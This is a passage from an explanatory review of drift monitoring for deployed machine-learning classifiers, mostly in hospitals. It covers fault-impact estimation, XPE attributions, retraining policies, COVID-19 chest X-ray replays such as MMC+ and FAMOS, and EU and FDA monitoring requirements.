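2. **Reproduce them.** If a failed join has blanked the activity features for half of the new users, blank them for half of the reference users and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does.
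3. **Reproduce the population change.** Use importance weighting to give the reference data the current mix of users, relying only on features that the known faults haven't affected.
4. **Estimate current performance.** Run the model on the altered, weighted reference data and score it against the known labels.
5. **Estimate the gain from repair.** Undo one fault, leave everything else as it is now, and score the model again.

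Suppose a model is 80% accurate for monthly subscribers and 95% accurate for yearly ones. Without the activity features, these figures fall to 60% and 90%. Monthly subscribers have risen from 50% to 80% of users, and the join now fails for half of all users.

| | Old mix of users | Current mix |
|---|---|---|
| Join works | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Join fails for half | 81.3% | 74.5% |

The estimated current accuracy is 74.5%. Repairing the join would raise it by 8.5 points but wouldn't recover the other 4.5 points of the fall, which come from the change in users. Testing the repair on the old mix of users would give a gain of only 6.3 points.

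Leest and colleagues first tested how methods perform when they assume the wrong cause. They tested importance weighting and optimal transport, which pairs each new case with a similar reference case and copies the reference label. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and runs from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
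|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked when the users had changed, and optimal transport worked when the join had failed. When both had happened, each method did worse than assuming that performance hadn't changed.

They then added simulated faults to real datasets and compared estimates that reproduced both kinds of change. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

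| Data | Fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmark tasks | Missing values | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Subscribers leaving | Missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Subscribers leaving | Out-of-date values | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Loan defaults | Changed calculations | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The method didn't win on every measure. For the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change was slightly better.

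Estimates of the gain from repair were more accurate with the population change than without it for every dataset, type of fault and measure. For missing values in the subscriber data, repairs changed accuracy by 2.4 points on average. The estimated gain was off by 0.9 points with the population change and 1.6 without it.

These experiments mostly assumed that the owner had identified every fault correctly. In another test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates improved as the owner identified more of them, and even with just one identified, they beat importance weighting on average in every dataset. Leest and colleagues didn't test what happens when the owner blames the wrong fault.

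They also followed the subscriber model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults, while labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a failed join affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. A wrong mapping of payment methods mattered more. In week 9, an update that changed the units of money was by far the most valuable fault to repair. The method identified it but underestimated the gain, and without the population change it would have estimated a slight loss. By week 12, refreshing the out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because sensitivity would have fallen by more than precision rose.

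The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The simulated faults didn't cause this fall, and its cause is unknown. Like other methods based on importance weighting, this one can miss concept shift.

The method flagged a fault whenever a test was significant at the 10% level. With five independent tests, up to 41% of weeks without faults would have at least one false flag. These false flags should do little harm, because the method would reproduce only a small difference due to chance and estimate almost no gain from repairing it.

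### Explanatory performance estimation

When the pipeline's records don't identify a fault, the owner can look for the features through which a shift harms the model's performance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called explanatory performance estimation (XPE). XPE uses optimal transport to pair each new case with a reference case, whose label it copies to the new case. It then resets different subsets of features to their old values and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the model's loss among the features.

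Suppose the fever classifier also uses the patient's pulse. For one pair of patients, the loss is 0.1 with both old values, 0.8 with only the new temperature, 0.2 with only the new pulse, and 0.9 with both new values. Temperature accounts for 0.7 of the 0.8 increase and pulse for 0.1, so an engineer should check the temperature feed first.

Copying labels works only if the shift changes how cases look without changing their correct labels. Decker and colleagues prove that if the shift changes the probability of any label by at most ε, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is off by at most 2ε. The method suits shifts caused by a dirty lens or a faulty sensor, but not a change in users' behaviour, where optimal transport had an error of 0.41 in the table above.

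In the marker example, XPE's result depends on how it measures similarity. If adding or removing a marker counts as a smaller change than altering the lungs, XPE pairs images with similar lungs. It then correctly estimates 50% accuracy and attributes the loss to the marker. If altering the lungs counts as the smaller change, XPE copies the wrong labels and still estimates 80% accuracy.

To test the attributions, Decker and colleagues undid the shift in different sets of features and measured how well each set's total attribution correlated with the recovery in performance. Across four image datasets and eight kinds of corruption, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. They also tested two simpler methods, one based on changes in attributions and the other on which important features had shifted. The correlations for these methods never exceeded 0.32 and were usually close to zero.

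XPE was much less reliable for missing values in tables, with correlations of 0.12 or less in seven of eight tests. Locating the damage also doesn't guarantee a fix. On chest X-rays, removing the 5% of pixels with the highest attributions and retraining left 96% of the performance loss.

Concept shift breaks XPE's assumption. For this case, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of features whose relationship to the label must change in the model to recover the lost performance.

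### Harm and the type of shift

If some recent labels are available, the owner can measure harm directly, but the average may hide it. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. The difference may be acceptable overall but much larger for one group of patients. Their method tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance in any group above a minimum size. It also tests whether a change in the inputs or in P(Y|X) caused the drop, and which variables could explain it, so that the owner can correct the model for that group alone.

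Oda also uses the type of shift to choose the response, retraining the model if P(Y|X) has changed and keeping it if only the input distribution has. In simulations, retraining after a change in P(Y|X) raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one stream and from 86.7% to 91.7% on another. Retraining after a pure covariate shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

In the marker example, this rule can leave the failing classifier in use for the same reason that WATCH can miss the failure. Knowing the type of shift can help the owner choose a response, but the owner still has to establish harm first.

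### What each response costs after a false alarm

| Response | When it fits | Cost if nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The cause or the harm is still unclear | Reviewers' time |
| Repair | A pipeline step has changed | An engineer's time, plus the risk of breaking a working step |
| New threshold | The model still ranks cases well, but the best cutoff has moved | More missed cases or more needless follow-up |
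| Recalibration | The ranking is sound, but the probabilities are wrong | Labels, and slightly worse probabilities |
| Retraining | The model needs to learn a new relationship | Labels, computing, and a new model with unknown weaknesses |
| Withdrawal | The harm is serious and people can take over | All the benefit of a working model |

As with choosing thresholds, a response needs stronger evidence if it would waste more after a false alarm. In the marker example, a radiologist who takes five minutes per X-ray would need 100 minutes to label 20 recent ones. Withdrawing the classifier would mean reading all 100 X-rays each day, which takes more than eight hours.

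Recalibrating after a false alarm usually does little harm. Suppose half of patients are sick, but an audit of 100 happens to find 55 who are. Adjusting the model's probabilities to match would turn a 50% risk into 55% and a 20% risk into 23%. But recalibration can't fix the marker classifier after the wards move, because it would give everyone a risk of 50%, and no threshold could then separate the sick from the healthy.

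Sadeghian and colleagues assume that a review costs 5% as much as retraining, and that returning to an earlier version costs 20% as much. Under the earlier assumptions, a weekly test raises 65 alarms in 1,000 weeks, of which 16 are real. Retraining after every alarm would take 65 runs. Reviewing every alarm and retraining only after the real ones would cost as much as about 19 runs, if the reviews were always right and every failure needed retraining.

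The researchers' own policy is to retrain only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points. The new model then has to pass a trial on live cases. In 30 simulated runs, this policy led to retraining 60 times before the researchers introduced a shift, compared with 510 times when they retrained after every alarm. Some of those 510 may have been useful, because the original data also changed over time. On a stream with no documented shift, retraining the model 379 times on a fixed schedule did not improve accuracy.

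But a cautious policy can also reject useful models. When retraining was penalized no more than one wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or after every alarm gave the best or equal-best result on all 13 streams. Removing the trial improved the cautious policy on 11 of them, because the trial had rejected many useful models. The cautious policy clearly beat retraining on a schedule, retraining after every alarm and never retraining on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining equaled that for dozens or hundreds of wrong predictions. The simulations also did not test the benefit of human review, since nobody repaired anything after an alert.

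### Can retraining teach a new shortcut?

There is little direct evidence of this risk after real alarms, but the audio example from Meta and the cue-manipulation benchmarks described earlier make it plausible.

Retraining after a data fault can create a shortcut. If a database join fails only for the ward with the sickest patients, missing values will predict disease in the new training data. The retrained model may learn to rely on them, then miss sick patients from that ward once the join works again.

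Before releasing a retrained model, the owner can repeat the editing tests on it, including a test that blanks features at random, and run it on labelled cases from before the alarm. In the fever example, the new model would flag none of the old patients, which would expose the problem. If the definition of the disease has changed, however, a good new model should disagree with some of the old labels, so a poor score on old cases doesn't always mean the model is faulty.

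## How have monitors performed in real deployments?

Most of the detailed figures on monitors in hospitals come from replays, in which researchers run a monitor on past data in date order, as though the classifier had been in use at the time. The data contain real changes, and researchers can usually look up what happened next, but nobody has to investigate the alarms. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrospective tests of a classifier from silent deployment, in which the classifier processes live cases but staff don't see its output, and from use in patient care. The same distinction applies to monitors.

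*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists programmes that monitor classifiers in live use at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. The Mayo Clinic runs daily, weekly and annual checks on how much staff use each tool, how it fails and whether its data has drifted. The paper gives no alarm counts for any of the three programmes.

The review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions that a widely used sepsis warning system couldn't adapt to a change in the patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and had to be switched off. The review doesn't say whether a monitor or the staff noticed the problem, or how long it took.

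### The arrival of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test for monitors because its timing is known and it changed hospital data in several ways at once. Signs of infection that had been rare on chest X-rays became common, and fewer people came to hospital for other reasons. Researchers have tested monitors on data from this period at hospitals in Ontario and Massachusetts.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) used a classifier for 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The monitor combined an embedding of each image with the classifier's outputs, then used an MMD test to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one. It detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay, while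 the classifier's average AUC hardly changed. Because both periods moved forward in time, the alarm could stop once both fell within the pandemic, even if the images still differed from pre-pandemic ones.

*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) describes a replay of the monitor MMC+ on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from one Massachusetts hospital. MMC+ measures how much the last 30 days differ from a three-month reference period in the information stored with each image, an embedding of the image, and the classifier's outputs. It divides each difference by its usual variation in the reference period and averages the results into one score, which is near 0 when nothing has changed.

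MMC+ raises an alarm when the score reaches 10. The researchers derived this threshold from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

chance of a score of T or more ≤ 1/(1 + T²)

With T = 10, the chance is at most about 1% per window. The researchers could therefore set the threshold before the pandemic data arrived, without any examples of drift.

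Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020. Merkow and colleagues moved the 30-day window forward one day at a time. After the declaration, 27 of the windows stayed below the threshold, which fits a first alarm about 27 days later. Much of this delay comes from the length of the window, because two weeks into the emergency about half of the days in it were still from before the declaration. A 15-day window responded sooner but gave a noisier score.

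Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They ran an MMD test on the model's outputs. The test detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but when they used a 14-day window that moved forward each day, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. Pooling several months of data can dilute a change that lasts only a few weeks.

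### How many of the alarms were false

Merkow and colleagues report no false alarms in the 234 windows before the emergency. This is weaker evidence of a low false alarm rate than 234 independent windows of new data would be. Counting back 234 days from 10 March 2020 gives a start date in July 2019, so most of these windows cover the months that supplied the training and reference data. Only 69 of them ended in 2020, and neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days. A monitor that raised a false alarm every three months on average would have about a 46% chance of raising none in 69 days.

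Merkow and colleagues also ran two monitors based on p-values on the same data, one using MMD and the other using a separate test for each feature with a Bonferroni correction. Both crossed their alarm thresholds repeatedly when no substantial shift had occurred. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the large samples, which is plausible because the hospital performed nearly 3,800 studies a month. The comparison also favours MMC+, because the nominal false alarm rate per window was 5% for the MMD test and at most 1% for MMC+. Four of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring tools of this kind.

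In the Toronto replay, Subasri and colleagues tested every day for 18 months and got the best results from updating the model when the p-value fell below 0.01. Even if nothing had changed, that threshold would produce false alarms on five or six days on average over that period.

The FAMOS study shows how hard it can be to tell whether an alarm is false. It ran two commercial chest X-ray products on past images from two groups of UK hospitals, 898 from one and 564 from the other. For each finding a product could report, a CUSUM chart tracked whether the odds of a positive output had doubled or halved, after adjusting for age and sex. The study set each chart's threshold by simulation to give a 5% chance of a false alarm.

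Four charts raised an alarm. One product reported more cases of a type of lung opacity than expected, and fewer cases of two findings in the aorta. The other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts, and acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. If each product had 20 findings, with one chart for increases and one for decreases in each finding, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce four alarms on average. The researchers had no true diagnoses to compare with the outputs, so they couldn't determine whether the alarms were due to chance.

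FAMOS also flagged 78 of the 898 images at one site as unusual. It set the threshold near the 90th percentile of those same images' scores, so it would flag almost 10% of any collection, whether or not anything had changed. The flags were still useful for quality control because most of the flagged images had visible problems, such as a badly positioned patient, an implant or an artefact.

The image checks and CUSUM results for the other site were lost because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days and the researchers extracted it too late. In a live deployment, the same mistake could leave a hospital unable to investigate an alarm or work out when a failure began. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the platform.

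### Whether the alarms meant harm

The MMC+ score stayed high from April 2020 until the data ended in mid-2021, so the monitor in effect raised one continuous alarm for more than a year. During that time, the classifier became worse at some tasks and better at others. The table shows how often the AUC for a finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference-period average.

| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more | Change in AUC during the pandemic |
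|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% | Rose |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 90.7% | 38.5% | Rose slightly |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% | Rose slightly |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 88.5% | Moved both ways |
| Fluid in the lungs | 84.5% | 81.0% | Moved both ways |

Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. However, a low score did not guarantee that the classifier was working as before. The AUC for detecting an enlarged heart was outside its normal range in 29% of the windows in which the score was below the threshold.

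Image metadata suggested that the clearest failure came from a change in how the X-rays were taken. The share taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. Such images make the heart look larger, and the AUC for an enlarged heart fell over the same period. Staff would have had to find this possible cause themselves if the monitor had reported only the combined score.

An average over many findings can also hide failures. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but F1 scores for individual findings were more sensitive. Both X-ray studies used software to extract true labels from radiologists' reports, so some of the measured change in performance could reflect changes in how radiologists wrote during the pandemic.

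Some changes in the Toronto study were less serious than they looked. Two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version, and the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, the numbers of two other blood tests changed, and the monitor detected both changes. The model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. A model trained at teaching hospitals worked at community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did not transfer as well to teaching hospitals.

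The score in *CheXstray*, the predecessor of MMC+, seemed much more closely linked to the classifier's performance. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) replayed a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital and created the shifts themselves. When they added X-rays taken from the side, which the classifier had never been trained on, the AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the score fell with it. When they removed all the ordinary images, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and the score fell again.

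These shifts were far larger than most that a hospital would see. In another experiment, they replaced the incoming images with ones the classifier found hard. They had also used hard images to weight the parts of the score, so the score was partly designed to detect that failure. When they added X-rays of children, the score fell much more sharply than the AUC. They argue that an alarm would still be right, because hospitals aren't usually allowed to use such classifiers on children. An alarm can therefore be useful even when accuracy has barely changed, if the classifier is being used on patients it was never approved for.

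Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show why alarms based on embeddings can be so unspecific. A classifier's last layer turns a long list of internal numbers into a few outputs, and many changes to the list cancel out along the way. For example, if

output = 2 × a + 1 × b

then raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Badea and colleagues made changes of this kind to the internal numbers of two chest X-ray classifiers. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, although the outputs were the same to 13 decimal places. A monitor of the outputs raised none.

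They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as adding noise or changing the contrast. The monitor of internal numbers raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, and the monitor of outputs for 52%. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much less accurate the probabilities had become, while the internal numbers did no better than guessing the average loss. However, the internal numbers were the best guide to losses in AUC. Both classifiers had failed the quality standard that the researchers set in advance, so the ranking may not hold for better classifiers.

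### Resetting the monitor and updating the model

After a permanent change, a monitor that still uses an old reference period will keep raising an alarm. When Merkow and colleagues gave MMC+ a new reference period, October to December 2020, its score returned to the normal range. This reset the monitor but did not change the classifier, whose AUC for an enlarged heart was still low, although they say it restores the model's stability. They intend the reset to follow an audit and any necessary repairs. A hospital that skipped the audit would turn off a correct alarm and accept the lower performance as the new standard.

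Subasri and colleagues instead used alarms to trigger model updates, and report that this raised the model's AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with not updating it. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had an AUC of at most 0.56, barely better than chance. Elsewhere in the paper, its AUC is between 0.75 and 0.87 for five groups of diagnoses. An improvement is plausible, but one this large is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The researchers also tuned the update settings in the simulation, including the p-value threshold and the amount of recent data, so a hospital that must choose them in advance may gain less.

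### Evidence from outside medicine

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) measured how models age without retraining. The researchers applied four standard types of model to datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. Quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers built the models for the study, and companies retrain many of their models regularly, so the 91% figure isn't the share of deployed products that fail.

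Figures on alarms from online services are less direct. Shankar and colleagues measured a 2.1-fold gain in precision on Instagram data. That could mean a rise from 10% to 21%, with most alarms still false, or from 40% to 84%, with few false. If the ratio compares two average precisions, the older method's precision was at most 48%, so at least half of its alarms were false.

### The case for statistical guarantees

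Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. They propose one test for whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance, and another for whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. If accuracy falls from 97% to 91%, the classifier exceeds a 5-point tolerance but still meets a 90% minimum, so the owner has to decide which limit matters. Another test checks whether errors have shifted from one kind of patient to another, which can happen without changing the overall error rate.

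They find several alternatives less suitable. A model that updates itself continuously leaves no fixed version to audit. Bayesian methods for detecting a change need reliable prior probabilities, which hospitals seldom have. Conformal methods assume that cases could have come in any order, which is often untrue in hospitals. The last objection partly applies to their own tests too, which assume that cases within each period are independent.

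Merkow and colleagues, unlike Dolin and colleagues, consider measuring the size of a change a better basis for monitoring than testing hypotheses. But the two approaches overlap. The MMC+ threshold comes from a limit on the false alarm rate, so it works much like a hypothesis test, and Dolin and colleagues' test of performance includes a minimum size of change. The main difference is that MMC+ measures changes in the data, while a test of performance measures harm.

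### Labels, staff time and small sites

Dolin and colleagues accept that labels are the main obstacle, and their list of open problems includes several ways to use fewer labels. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for labels. Drift alarms can also show that an audit's sampling plan is out of date. Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate for men and 80% for women, and a hospital always audits 90 men and 10 women because 90% of its patients were once men. If 90% of its patients are now women, the classifier's true accuracy has fallen from about 91% to about 81%, but the audit still gives 91%.

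Staff time is also scarce. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. At about 21 hours per audit of 250 X-rays, a hospital that audited ten classifiers four times a year would spend over 800 hours on audits, roughly half of one radiologist's working year. Soin and colleagues write that asking doctors to rate a classifier's output as they work would reduce the time the classifier saves them.

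Small hospitals also have trouble collecting enough cases. In one experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample with images of men only. With samples of 4,000 images, their monitor detected the change when they replaced 40% of the images. With samples of 500, it never detected the change, even when they replaced half. The hospital system they studied contributed about 130 suitable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 took a month. A hospital with 10 a day would need more than a year.

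A simpler monitor can sometimes detect a shift with far fewer cases. If half of the patients are initially men, replacing a randomly chosen 40% of the sample with men raises their share to 70%. Given a large reference sample, a test on recorded sex would detect that change 80% of the time with about 50 patients. Small hospitals may therefore do better to start by monitoring recorded data about patients and equipment.

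However, this works only for recorded facts. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that the traits that define an important group of patients are often unmeasured or unknown. Hospitals could also combine their results, and FAMOS was designed to share summaries without moving patient data, but combined results can hide a local change. At the Massachusetts hospital, the emergency department's data shifted and stayed shifted, while one outpatient operating room had a 50-day gap in its data and then returned to normal.

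### What regulators require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a plan for monitoring it after release. The monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks, and the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Hospitals and other users may supply the data. The article sets no maximum false alarm rate, minimum statistical power or limit on detection delay.

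Dolin and colleagues say that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) emphasises continued evaluation of medical software, including statistically valid monitoring of its performance in use. They also cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have unpublished plans. Even so, the FDA can't have generally required a published plan for registration.
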